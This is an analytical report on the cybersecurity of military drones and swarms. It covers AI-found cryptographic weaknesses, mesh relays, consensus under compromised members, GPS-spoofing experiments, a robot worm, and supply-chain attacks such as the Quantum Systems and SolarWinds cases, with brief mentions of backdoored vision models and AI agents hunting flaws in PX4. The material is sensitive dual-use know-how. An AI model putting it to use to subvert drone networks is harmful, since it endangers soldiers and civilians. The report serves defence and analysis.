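Drones that still use radio links depend on cryptography, and in 2026 AI models began to find flaws in its mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes authenticate messages with a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use.

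Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without breaking it. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. The attack made no drone link less safe because nobody had deployed HAWK.

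The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and Anthropic says full AES is not broken. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. A drone link sending a thousand such messages a second would need about 10²¹ years to send them all.

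The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December may matter more, because they concern cryptography already in use. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

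Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had told owners of US national security systems to speed up the same change. The agency is particularly concerned about equipment whose cryptography is hard to replace, such as chips that check the signature on a device's built-in software. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that existing rules require new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

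The flaws are probably in older public-key methods, which use separate public and secret keys. The newer standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and the NSA wants owners to list their public-key algorithms. A drone and its ground station may use the older methods to identify each other and agree on a shared key at the start of a flight. If a soldier loads the shared key by hand before take-off, the link may not depend on those methods.

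The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. An enemy might one day decrypt drone video recorded this year and learn how an army searches for targets. To forge a command, however, the enemy would have to break the authentication while the drone still uses the same keys.

Nobody outside the companies and the government knows which algorithms are weak or how much computing an attack would take, and it is not public whether any weapon relies on them. Another country may have made the same discoveries and kept them secret. But an enemy would not have needed new mathematics to watch the Predator video, steal Rodday's police drone or send commands to a PX4 drone with signing switched off. Using existing cryptography would probably protect cheap drones more than replacing it would.

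The replacements carry some uncertainty too. Shortly before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakens the mathematical basis of two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research found no practical way to break them, but the company is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Armies therefore need equipment that lets them change the algorithm again. This may be easier for makers of small attack drones, who can put new software in next month's batch, than for owners of a large aircraft that has to fly with the same radio for twenty years.

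## How one compromised drone can affect a network

Drones that work together accept messages from one another as well as from an operator. In the sawmill strike, two drones turned towards a yard because the first drone had reported a lorry there. An enemy who had taken over the first drone, or only deceived its camera, could have sent the other two to a different building without hacking either of them.

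### What drones exchange

Drones in a swarm share positions, sightings and tasks. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe the usual cycle in a swarm without a central controller. Each drone measures its position and speed, sends them to the others, calculates how far away the others are and chooses its next movement. The software balances reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. Each aim produces a push in some direction, and the drone follows the sum of the pushes. One false position can therefore change the course of every drone that uses it.

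Some swarms divide up tasks by auction. Each drone bids, for example based on its distance from a place that needs searching, and the best bid wins. Jung, Ahad and colleagues found in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* that one such program did not exclude crashed drones from the auction, so it could assign a task to one and wait indefinitely. An enemy could cause the same delay with a compromised drone that won auctions and then did nothing.

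How much an enemy gains from one drone depends on where the decisions are made.

| Who decides | Gain from an ordinary drone | Gain from the most important member |
|---|---|---|
| A central computer, which collects reports and sends orders | A way to feed the computer false reports | Control over every drone's orders |
| A lead drone, which the others follow | Little, if the others use only the leader's position | Control over where the group flies |
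| Each drone, using its neighbours' reports | Influence over the neighbours, and through them over others | More influence, if it is in contact with many drones |

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, warns that a central hub would be a vulnerable target. But an army can guard a single ground computer more easily than its drones, which regularly fall into enemy territory. A lead drone is a single point of failure that also flies over the enemy. If it is lost, software can choose a new leader, but an enemy may then be able to get a compromised drone chosen.

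An army can combine a mesh network with any of these arrangements, since the mesh only carries messages. A compromised radio can drop or delay the messages it relays, and it can also read or change them if the network lacks encryption and authentication.

### The mesh radios over Kyiv

In January 2026 Russia was fitting Starlink satellite terminals to its drones on a large scale, according to ISW (2026), an American research institute. The terminals let operators steer drones far behind the front. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, then cut the Russians off. ISW dates this to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish institute, writes that terminals not registered in Ukraine lost their signal on 5 February.

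Losing Starlink sped up Russia's switch to mesh radios, which it was already using. Ukrainian military intelligence had reported Chinese mesh modems in Gerbera drones in 2024, according to Zayakin and Ryan X (2026), in *China's drone modem pipeline*. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) described chains of relay drones three months before the cut-off.

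In a typical attack, some drones near the border connect to ground repeaters in Russia or Belarus and relay signals to drones deeper inside Ukraine. Video returns to the operator by a similar route. Operators can now control drones at about 150 to 175 kilometres, roughly twice as far as a year earlier, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*.

On 29 September Russian forces released video of a drone hitting a business centre in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said a second jet-powered drone was circling above the site at almost three kilometres, relaying the signal and filming (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). He ruled out help from Russian agents in this strike, but on 3 October The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026) reported that he thought Russia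 might have hidden repeaters in the city.

The relay's height helps to explain how the strike worked. By the radio-horizon formula used earlier for spoofing transmitters, a 100-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from at most about 82 kilometres away, but it can reach a relay at 3,000 metres from about 265 kilometres if the signal is strong enough. Kyiv is roughly 100 kilometres from Belarus, so a low-flying drone over the city would be below the mast's horizon, but the relay overhead would be in contact with both the mast and the drone.

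A single chain of relays is fragile. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND told Moroziuk that a mesh is more like three or four chains side by side, with signals crossing between them. Suppose a signal has to pass through four relays, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving. A single chain works in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of cases. With two relays at each stage, and contact between all neighbouring stages, the signal gets through unless both relays at some stage are lost:

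(1 − 0.1²)⁴ ≈ 96 per cent.

The extra relays also give an intruder more ways in. If an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each relay, the chance of taking over at least one rises from 3.9 per cent with four relays to 7.7 per cent with eight. A mesh improves availability, but it can put integrity at greater risk if the drones don't check that commands come from the operator.

Drone mesh networks are hard to jam. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* argues that an enemy has to jam every drone in the network. Stopping a single drone would only require overwhelming its own receiver, but that is difficult when a relay is circling just above it. Calibre Defence, a British consultancy, concludes that Ukraine cannot yet reliably suppress these mesh links, according to a Ukrainian summary by Texty.org.ua.

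If the Russian drones over Kyiv only relay signals while people steer them, they are not a swarm. An enemy who compromised one could interfere with the control links that pass through it, but couldn't mislead the other drones by sending them a false position, because their software wouldn't use it. Captured modems may help Ukraine get into the network. Zayakin and Ryan X examined one from a Gerbera drone that somebody had obtained privately in Ukraine. If all the modems in an attack used the same key, and a drone that failed to explode still had that key in its memory, Ukraine might be able to join the network. But if Russian crews load new keys before every attack, an old modem is useful mainly for studying the hardware.

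Standard equipment could make a single flaw more useful to an attacker. Zayakin and Ryan X estimate that one Chinese company, Xingkai Tech, supplies about half of the high-power mesh modems in Geran and Gerbera drones. According to Beskrestnov, quoted by UNN, Russia is standardising its equipment and combining drone control into a single network. This makes it easier for one type of drone to relay signals for another, but a weakness in the common modem would affect every type that uses it.

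### One false report among five

Suppose five drones report how far along a road a lorry is, in hundreds of metres, as 10, 10, 11, 11 and 100. An enemy controls the fifth drone. The plain average is

(10 + 10 + 11 + 11 + 100) ÷ 5 = 28.4,

which is about 1.8 kilometres from where the other four drones place the lorry. A trimmed average leaves out the highest and lowest reports:

(10 + 11 + 11) ÷ 3 ≈ 10.7.

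Whatever number the fifth drone sends, the trimmed average stays between 10.3 and 10.7, so the enemy can move it by only about 33 metres. The method fails if more drones are compromised than it allows for. If two of the five report 100 and the software still drops only one value at each end, the result is (10 + 11 + 100) ÷ 3 ≈ 40.3.

Trimming can also remove a correct report. If four drones mistake a decoy for the launcher and only the fifth sees the real one, the software will discard the fifth drone's report.

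In a large swarm, a drone may be in contact with only a few neighbours. The drones can still reach a common value if each one repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. But if one drone never updates its value and keeps sending 100, the whole group drifts to 100.

With the same five drones all in contact, the four honest ones start at an average of 10.5. After one round they are at 28.4, then 42.7, then 54.2. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after *n* rounds their value is

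100 − 89.5 × 0.8ⁿ.

The average reaches 90.4 after ten rounds and 99.0 after twenty. It keeps rising because the honest drones include the fifth drone's 100 in every new average, while the fifth drone never changes its value. Adding more honest drones would slow the drift but not stop it. A broken sensor stuck at 100 would have the same effect.

If the drones also discard extreme values in every round, they settle between 10 and 11. LeBlanc and colleagues showed in 2013 that this requires a sufficiently connected network. Suppose ten drones form two groups of five, one starting at 10 and the other at 20. Each drone communicates with every other drone in its own group and with one drone in the other group. Every drone discards the one value from the other group as extreme, so the two groups never agree, even though no drone is compromised.

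In one method, each drone discards up to *f* of the values it receives that are above its own and up to *f* that are below it, where *f* is the largest number of compromised drones among any drone's contacts. The method works if, for any two separate groups within the swarm, at least one group contains a drone with 2*f* + 1 or more contacts outside that group. Five drones that are all in contact with one another meet this condition for one compromised drone, but a swarm spread out along a river may not.

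### Agreeing on an order

Drones can average their position estimates, but they can't use averaging to choose between orders such as "attack" and "wait". In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease considered how a group can agree on an order when some members may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them behave this way. Ten drones can therefore withstand up to three compromised ones.

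A network of three drones is too small to withstand even one compromised drone. Suppose a lead drone sends an order to drones B and C. B receives "attack" from the leader, but C reports that the leader's order was "wait". Either the leader sent two different orders or C is passing on a false one. B receives the same messages in both cases, so its software cannot determine which drone is compromised. With a fourth drone, B can compare three versions and follow the majority.

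The method assumes that every message arrives, and that the receiver knows which member sent it and can tell when a message is missing. An enemy who can jam the radios may break the first assumption. Digital signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit because C can no longer alter the leader's order without being caught. If the leader signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and see that the leader is at fault.

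Agreement doesn't make a report true. Ten honest drones with the same vision model may all identify the same plywood decoy as a launcher.

### Experiments with swarms

Yao and colleagues found that an enemy can crash one drone by deceiving another. In one of their simulations, false satellite signals shifted drone 4's reported position, and the drone moved to the right. Drone 5 was about to pass an obstacle, and the pull to stay in formation with drone 4 outweighed the push away from the obstacle, so drone 5 flew into it. Authentication would not have prevented this, because drone 4 was a genuine member reporting the position its receiver had calculated.

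The position errors were only 5 or 10 metres, which many defences ignore because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. The table shows the share of 100 simulated missions in which the researchers' search program found a way to cause a crash.

| Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| 10 metres | 49% | 59% | 74% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable because their drones were closer together and had less room to avoid the obstacle. The program found no attacks on a second type of swarm software, but an improved version found attacks on both, with average success rates of 60.2 and 86.5 per cent.

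These figures overstate the danger in the field. The search program could repeat a mission with different timings until a drone crashed, while an attacker usually gets one attempt. Replacing the guided search with random guesses cut the success rate for five drones and a 10-metre error from 49 to 8 per cent, even with repeated attempts. The attacker also had to know the route, the obstacle's position and the swarm's software. The simulated drones used only GPS to avoid collisions, so a camera or rangefinder might have prevented many of the crashes.

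An enemy can also disrupt a swarm without compromising any of its drones. Jung and colleagues sent simulated attack drones close to swarms of 4 to 15, without letting them collide. They tested each of four research programs for 24 hours and found 42 flaws that caused a crash or made a mission take more than twice as long as usual, all of which the developers confirmed. The team also reproduced one crash with real drones in a laboratory. *RSFuzz* (2024) uses attack drones in a similar way.

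Some flaws were hard to fix separately. In one program, a drone far from its swarm flew straight back towards it, even if a wall was in the way, because the pull to rejoin the group was stronger than the push away from the wall. Changing six lines of code stopped the crashes but often left the swarm stuck, which required another fix.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* describes tests of two collision-avoidance programs in simulators and on Crazyflies, small quadcopters popular with researchers. A single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide. Tests on real drones are better evidence than simulation alone, but Crazyflies in a laboratory are very different from armed drones facing wind and jamming. All these experiments show how to disrupt a swarm, which would be easier than making it attack a target the enemy chose.

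### Malware that could spread between robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and an attacker could use this function to take complete control of them.

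The researchers said that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. A program that spreads this way is called a worm. If every infected robot took over one more each minute, there would be 64 infected robots after six minutes, starting from one, provided enough robots were in range.

The robots protected this function with encryption, but every unit contained the same keys (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025). Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them against all the others. *Cybersecurity AI* nevertheless rates the humanoid's security design as the most mature its authors had seen in commercial robotics, so even a manufacturer that takes security seriously can make this mistake.

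The researchers inferred from the flaw that a worm was possible. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a later survey, also says only that the attack "could potentially become wormable". Bluetooth's short range would limit such a worm mainly to robots in the same building or convoy. A worm that used a similar flaw in a mesh radio could spread much farther, since these radios are built to reach distant drones.

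### Whether one hack could turn a whole swarm

In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly imagine a cyberattack that subtly changes a swarm's targeting software so that the drones attack civilian infrastructure, but they present no experiment. An enemy might do this before take-off by sending a malicious update to the whole fleet. To do it in flight from one compromised drone, the enemy would have to get the other drones to accept that drone's messages as orders and carry them out before an operator intervened.

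If all the drones in a network share one secret key, an enemy who extracts it from any of them can pose as the operator, because a drone that can check a message with a shared key can also produce a valid one. If each pair of drones has its own key instead, an enemy who captures one drone can impersonate that drone but not the others. Shared keys are still appealing because they are simpler. With pairwise keys, a swarm of 50 needs 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 keys, although each drone stores only 49 of them.

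Digital signatures protect the operator's orders with fewer keys. The secret key stays on the ground, so an enemy who took a captured drone apart could not sign orders. The enemy could still send false sightings in that drone's name until someone noticed the capture and told the other drones to reject its messages, which may be impossible while the enemy is jamming them.

Separate keys don't help against a flaw in the software that handles messages, because every drone with the same version and settings has it. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes how AI agents searched for flaws in PX4 and a similar free program, ArduPilot. They proposed 428, of which 105 previously unknown flaws remained after automated filtering and checks by people. In eight cases, the software failed to properly apply safeguards such as limits on where a drone may fly. Many of the 105 may be useless to an outsider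 who can't send the drone commands, but they show that shared flight software can contain many undiscovered flaws. Using different software on different drones would limit the damage from any one flaw, but the army would have to maintain and test several programs.

Local checks can stop a drone from acting on a false message, even one sent with a valid key. A drone in the sawmill strike could refuse any target outside the area that its crew had loaded before take-off, and use its own camera to check a sighting reported by another drone. Suppose a compromised drone sends nine others to a civilian van, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a command vehicle. There is a 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37 per cent chance that at least one will attack, although it is practically impossible that all nine will. If all nine use the same vision model, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

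*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting some of these checks on a separate programmable chip. The chip could reject messages that are too old, require several drones to support a group decision and block sensitive actions until a person approves them. A simpler layer below it would limit what the motors can do. The chip's rules would still apply if an intruder corrupted the main software. The design has no prototype, and the paper describes changing the rules when drones join or leave during a mission as an unsolved problem.

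Trust scoring gives less weight to members whose earlier reports proved wrong. One simple score is

(correct reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2).

A new drone starts with a score of 0.5, and one whose 98 reports were all correct has a score of 0.99. This method works well against a broken sensor, which keeps producing errors, but badly against an enemy who waits while a compromised drone builds a good record. If the drone's next report sends the swarm to the wrong building, its score falls only to 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98. The software could lower the score more for a serious error, but it would then also exclude honest drones after a single mistake. A fresh look at the target is therefore a better basis for an order to attack than the drone's record.

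## Attacks through software updates, ground computers and suppliers

A compromised drone can send false messages to its neighbours, but the neighbours may check what they receive. An enemy who corrupts the software before take-off can remove those checks on every drone that installs the new version. The drones in the sawmill strike had received a new vision model the week before, and their crew had no practical way to tell whether it was the one the developers had made.

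Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the enemy reaches the victim through a product or service that the victim already trusts.

### From the programmer to the drone

Programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program. A build server combines it with components from other suppliers and translates them into instructions that a processor can run. An update server distributes the finished file to customers. A ground computer downloads the file and runs it if it is mission-planning software, or otherwise loads it onto the aircraft.

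Suppose a manufacturer has ten customers. Each has one server of its own and 20 ground computers, and each ground computer serves ten drones.

| Where the enemy changes the software | Drones within reach | What the enemy needs |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 1 | Physical access, or a flaw in its radio software |
| One ground computer | 10 | An infected memory stick, for example |
| One customer's server | 200 | Access to that army's network |
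| The manufacturer's update server | 2,000 | Access to the company's network, and a way past any signature check |
| The build server or the source code | 2,000, perhaps in later versions too | Access to the company's best-guarded machines, or a job there |

A malicious file sent to more customers is also more likely to be noticed. If each of the ten customers has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting it, there is about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will, and that customer can warn the others.

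A company that makes components can be an even better target, because several manufacturers may use the same part. The Australian company CubePilot makes an autopilot that can control aeroplanes, multicopters, boats and submarines, according to Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’*. It mainly serves civilian customers but also supplies guidance systems to Ukraine. In July 2026 its chief executive, Philip Rowse, announced an investigation into a "security incident" affecting some of its systems, which the company had taken offline (Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026)). The incident could have been anything from stolen emails to altered autopilot software, so the announcement isn't evidence that any drone was at risk.

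### The Quantum Systems attack

Quantum Systems, a drone maker based near Munich, supplies the Vector reconnaissance drone to Ukraine and to the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. In late October 2026 the company detected a cyberattack. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) summarises the most detailed account, from the German magazine Der Spiegel. The attackers got into the corporate network and put malicious code on the update server, disguised as an update for Qbase, which operators use to plan Vector flights. The code spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, where an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

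The update raised suspicion because it arrived in an irregular way, according to SecurityLab's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), a Russian account of the case. Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reported that the Bundeswehr then stopped using all of Quantum Systems' drones. The Financial Times wrote that this kept the company out of a recent military exercise. On 13 November, Quantum Systems told Reuters that the drones were flying again and that no other customer had grounded them.

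The company had confirmed an "active cyberattack by hostile actors" in its own statement the day before. It said that its staff had contained the threat with the help of government agencies and that there was no risk to the people who operate its drones. It did not explain how the attackers got in or what their software could do.

Der Spiegel's account, which relied on security sources according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026), is more worrying because the malicious file had reached an army's servers. Both versions can be true if nobody installed the file, or if the company meant that the risk ended once it had removed the file. But "contained" understates an attack that had already reached several customers. There is no public information on how many of them installed the update or whether the attackers gained lasting access to any customer's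 network.

SecurityLab is more cautious than Der Spiegel about whether the drones escaped, writing only that nobody has confirmed an infection on board. Even if they did, an attacker who controls Qbase may not need to infect the aircraft, because operators also use the program to control flights and process the data the drones collect. Malicious software on a ground computer might move a waypoint, or shift a building's position in a reconnaissance report by 200 metres. The Vector is a reconnaissance drone, but a weapon could then fire at the false position.

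There is no evidence that the attackers planned anything of the kind. They may have wanted to steal flight plans, but outsiders can't tell without a public analysis of the malicious code. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Germany's military counter-intelligence service, its domestic intelligence agency and its cybersecurity office joined the investigation, and prosecutors in Bamberg opened a case against persons unknown (dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026)). Quantum Systems says that hackers target companies like it because they support Ukraine. That suggests a motive for Russia, but many governments would want inside information about a company that also supplies Spain and the Netherlands.

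The only clear military effect was that the Bundeswehr lost the use of its Vector drones, because it stopped flying them as a precaution. Germany could wait because it was not at war. A Ukrainian unit that relied on the Vector to find Russian artillery would have faced a much harder choice. The Bundeswehr was the only customer to stop flying, so the Ukrainians presumably continued.

### Firmware, tablets and captured drones

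An attack on a Russian update service in July 2025 also interrupted the supply of software, apparently without corrupting it. The service distributed "1001", replacement firmware (a device's built-in software) that Russian volunteers had written to adapt Chinese consumer drones for war. Soldiers loaded it on to new drones from dedicated terminals, often laptops. The news site The Record reported that hackers broke into the servers behind the terminals, displayed false messages on the terminals' screens and put the service out of action. The developers told users to disconnect the terminals but said they had found no sign of malicious code in the firmware.

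Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying, so the attack hurt units waiting to prepare new ones. The developers had an obvious interest in saying that their product was still safe. Even so, the false messages suggest that the hackers did not mind being noticed, which would be strange if they were trying to secretly alter the software on thousands of drones.

Russian hackers have also attacked the devices on which Ukrainian soldiers plan operations. In August 2023, Ukraine's security service said that Russia had captured military tablets on the battlefield and tried to use them to get into Ukrainian command systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand then published an analysis of the malware used in the attack, which they called Infamous Chisel and attributed to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military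 intelligence. The malware searched Android devices for files, including data from Ukrainian military apps, and opened a hidden connection for the attackers.

This attack mainly aimed to steal information, but an attacker with remote access to a planning tablet may also be able to change its maps. The agencies rated the malware's sophistication as low to medium and noted that its makers had done little to hide it. Ukraine's security service said it had stopped the operation, though it had good reason to say so whatever the outcome. The most useful detail for other armies is the likely way in, through a tablet that was already logged in and so had trusted access to the network. If the tablet's owner is dead or captured, there may be nobody to report it missing before the enemy uses it.

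Captured drones can also carry malware into the computers of the army that captured them. In April 2025, Forbes described a Russian video whose makers said they had found malicious software in captured Ukrainian drones. Some of it could supposedly damage the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, or stop Russian engineers from loading new software on to the drone. Other versions could supposedly let Ukraine locate or take over a drone that Russians had put back into use. The claims come from Russian social media, but the idea is sound. Armies take enemy drones apart to study them, and it is safest to examine the software on a computer with no other connections.

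In November 2026, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that a Russian attack drone shot down on 4 November had carried leaflets with QR codes as well as explosives. He thought the codes were probably a trap to steal data or infect phones. Fenbert (2026), in *Russia arming drones with propaganda, cyber threats, Ukraine's drone commander warns*, adds that the Kyiv Independent could not verify this. Any malicious software would have been on a website that the codes opened, which is a much simpler method than hiding it in the drone. It could still have military consequences if a soldier scanned a code with a phone they use for work.

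Some attackers impersonate a supplier instead of attacking the technology. Since February 2026, a group called GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones to get into the networks of Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies, according to 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026).

### The US Army's memo on its new command network

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is meant to connect American soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. In September 2025, a team led by the arms company Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft was building a prototype. The army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, reviewed the prototype's security that month, and Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the resulting memo a month later.

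Chiulli wrote that the army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without being detected. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system didn't log what users did. The army had not fully checked the applications from outside companies. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

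Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the project. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. The army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a normal process that had helped the army sort and address the flaws.

These answers are plausible for a prototype, and an army should find such problems at that stage. Large counts of flaws also tend to sound worse than they are, since automated scanners report many that nobody can exploit. The missing access limits and logs are more serious. An intruder with a junior clerk's password could read or misuse almost anything in the system, and investigators would have no record of it. Palantir's reply doesn't address that problem, because a secure platform can still be part of an insecure network. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the findings are "outdated" without a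 second review as detailed as the first.

### Cheaper flaws for both sides

Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software used to take a skilled specialist weeks or months. In 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws automatically. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

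By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws. Drone software, including PX4, has had far less scrutiny than OpenBSD, and AI agents have also found flaws in PX4.

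Defenders have some advantages because they have the source code and can search it for flaws before release. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could make repairs before attackers had a similar model. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the results, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found remained unrepaired.

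That delay matters more than the price of a search. Suppose a drone's software contains 20 flaws, any one of which would let an enemy in. The defender fixes some, and the enemy then has a certain chance of finding each one that remains. The percentages here are invented.

| | Share the defender fixes | Enemy's chance of finding each remaining flaw | Chance that the enemy finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
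| Without AI | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| AI on both sides, most flaws fixed | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| AI on both sides, nearly all fixed | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In the middle row, the defender has repaired far more flaws than before but is still in more danger. AI helps the defender overall only if almost every repair is installed on the drones. A company that updates its product every week may manage this, but it will be much harder for an army with several thousand drones stored in crates, some from a manufacturer that no longer exists.

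An enemy who obtains both the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what the developers fixed, and AI makes this comparison faster. A drone still waiting for the update may then be less safe than it was before the fix existed.

### Why a valid signature isn't enough

The manufacturer signs the hash of each update with a secret key, and ground computers use the matching public key to reject any file that doesn't fit the signature. An intruder who controls only the update server can then withhold an update or offer an old one with a known flaw, but can't get a forged one accepted. The software can also block old updates by rejecting any version number lower than the installed one.

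It isn't publicly known whether Qbase checks signatures or whether the malicious update had a valid signature. This is probably the most useful thing the investigators could reveal. If the update had no valid signature, customers need software that rejects updates without one. If it did, the attackers had breached more of Quantum Systems than its update server.

A signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show what the file does. If an intruder adds malicious code before the company signs the file, the company will sign the malicious code too, and the file will pass every customer's check. A signed vision model with a backdoor from poisoned training data will also pass.

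In 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into the system that the American software company SolarWinds used to build its network-management program. Their malware waited until a build began, swapped one source file for a malicious copy, and then put the original back, so programmers who looked at the source code saw nothing wrong. The company signed the resulting update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine US government agencies.

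Many companies keep the signing key in a separate device that never releases it. This prevents a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who can send files to the device can still get a malicious update signed. To recover, the manufacturer has to replace the public key on every machine. It can't safely do so with an update signed by the old key, because the intruder could send one too. If technicians have to connect a cable to each of the 2,000 drones in the earlier example, the work will take 500 hours at 15 minutes per drone.

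A manufacturer can also require two of three people to sign each update, each with a separate key. If a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting any one key, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.7 per cent. This doesn't help if an attacker has compromised the build server and all three people sign whatever it produces.

### Rebuilding, listing and releasing in stages

Reproducible builds address that weakness. Developers arrange the build so that the same source code always produces the same file, which requires removing details such as the time of day. A second organisation then builds the program on its own computers and compares the hashes. In the SolarWinds case, the two files would have differed because the second build server would have used the genuine source file. This is the best available check on a build server, and the three signers would be far more useful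 if each built the file separately.

Rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the result with the supplied version can't detect malicious code that was in the source from the start. In 2024 a volunteer who had spent about two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils project hid a backdoor in its widely used compression software. Anyone who built the official release would have got the same backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. An army also needs the source code to rebuild a program, and many arms companies don't want to hand it over. They could instead let a government laboratory do the second build under a confidentiality agreement.

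A component inventory lists all the parts of a program and their versions. When researchers discovered a severe flaw in the logging component Log4j in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their programs contained it. An army with good inventories could have found the affected programs in minutes by searching a database. Inventories are also useful for hardware. If CubePilot found that someone had tampered with one of its autopilots, its customers would need to know which of their drones had it.

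Inventories of software components are poor at detecting attacks, because an intruder won't add malicious code to the list. An enemy could also use them to learn which old components to study, so armies should keep them secret. They are still worth having, mainly because AI will keep finding flaws in common components, and armies need to know where those components are used.

In a staged release, the manufacturer sends an update to a few machines before the rest, to limit the damage if something is wrong with it. In July 2024, a mistake in an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose the manufacturer of the 2,000 drones sends each update to 20 of them, waits three days, sends it to another 200 and waits three more. If the update makes drones crash straight away, only 1 per cent of the fleet is affected. But malicious code that stays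 inactive for a month, or until the drone crosses a certain border, will pass both stages.

Waiting is also risky. If an enemy can work out an attack within a day by studying a repair, most of the fleet stays exposed for five more days while the manufacturer watches the first 220 drones. Ukrainian units that need a response to a new Russian jammer may not be willing to wait that long. Manufacturers could use a short delay for urgent repairs and a long one for everything else, but an intruder who controls the release system will mark the malicious update as urgent.

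The cheapest protection for a customer may be to keep an older version of the software, with its hash, on a computer that isn't connected to the network. If a supplier reports an attack, the crew can wipe a ground computer, install the old version and check the hash before the next flight. They lose the latest improvements, and the old version may have known flaws. It also won't help if the intruder was already in the build server when the manufacturer compiled that version.

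## Testing, human approval and international rules

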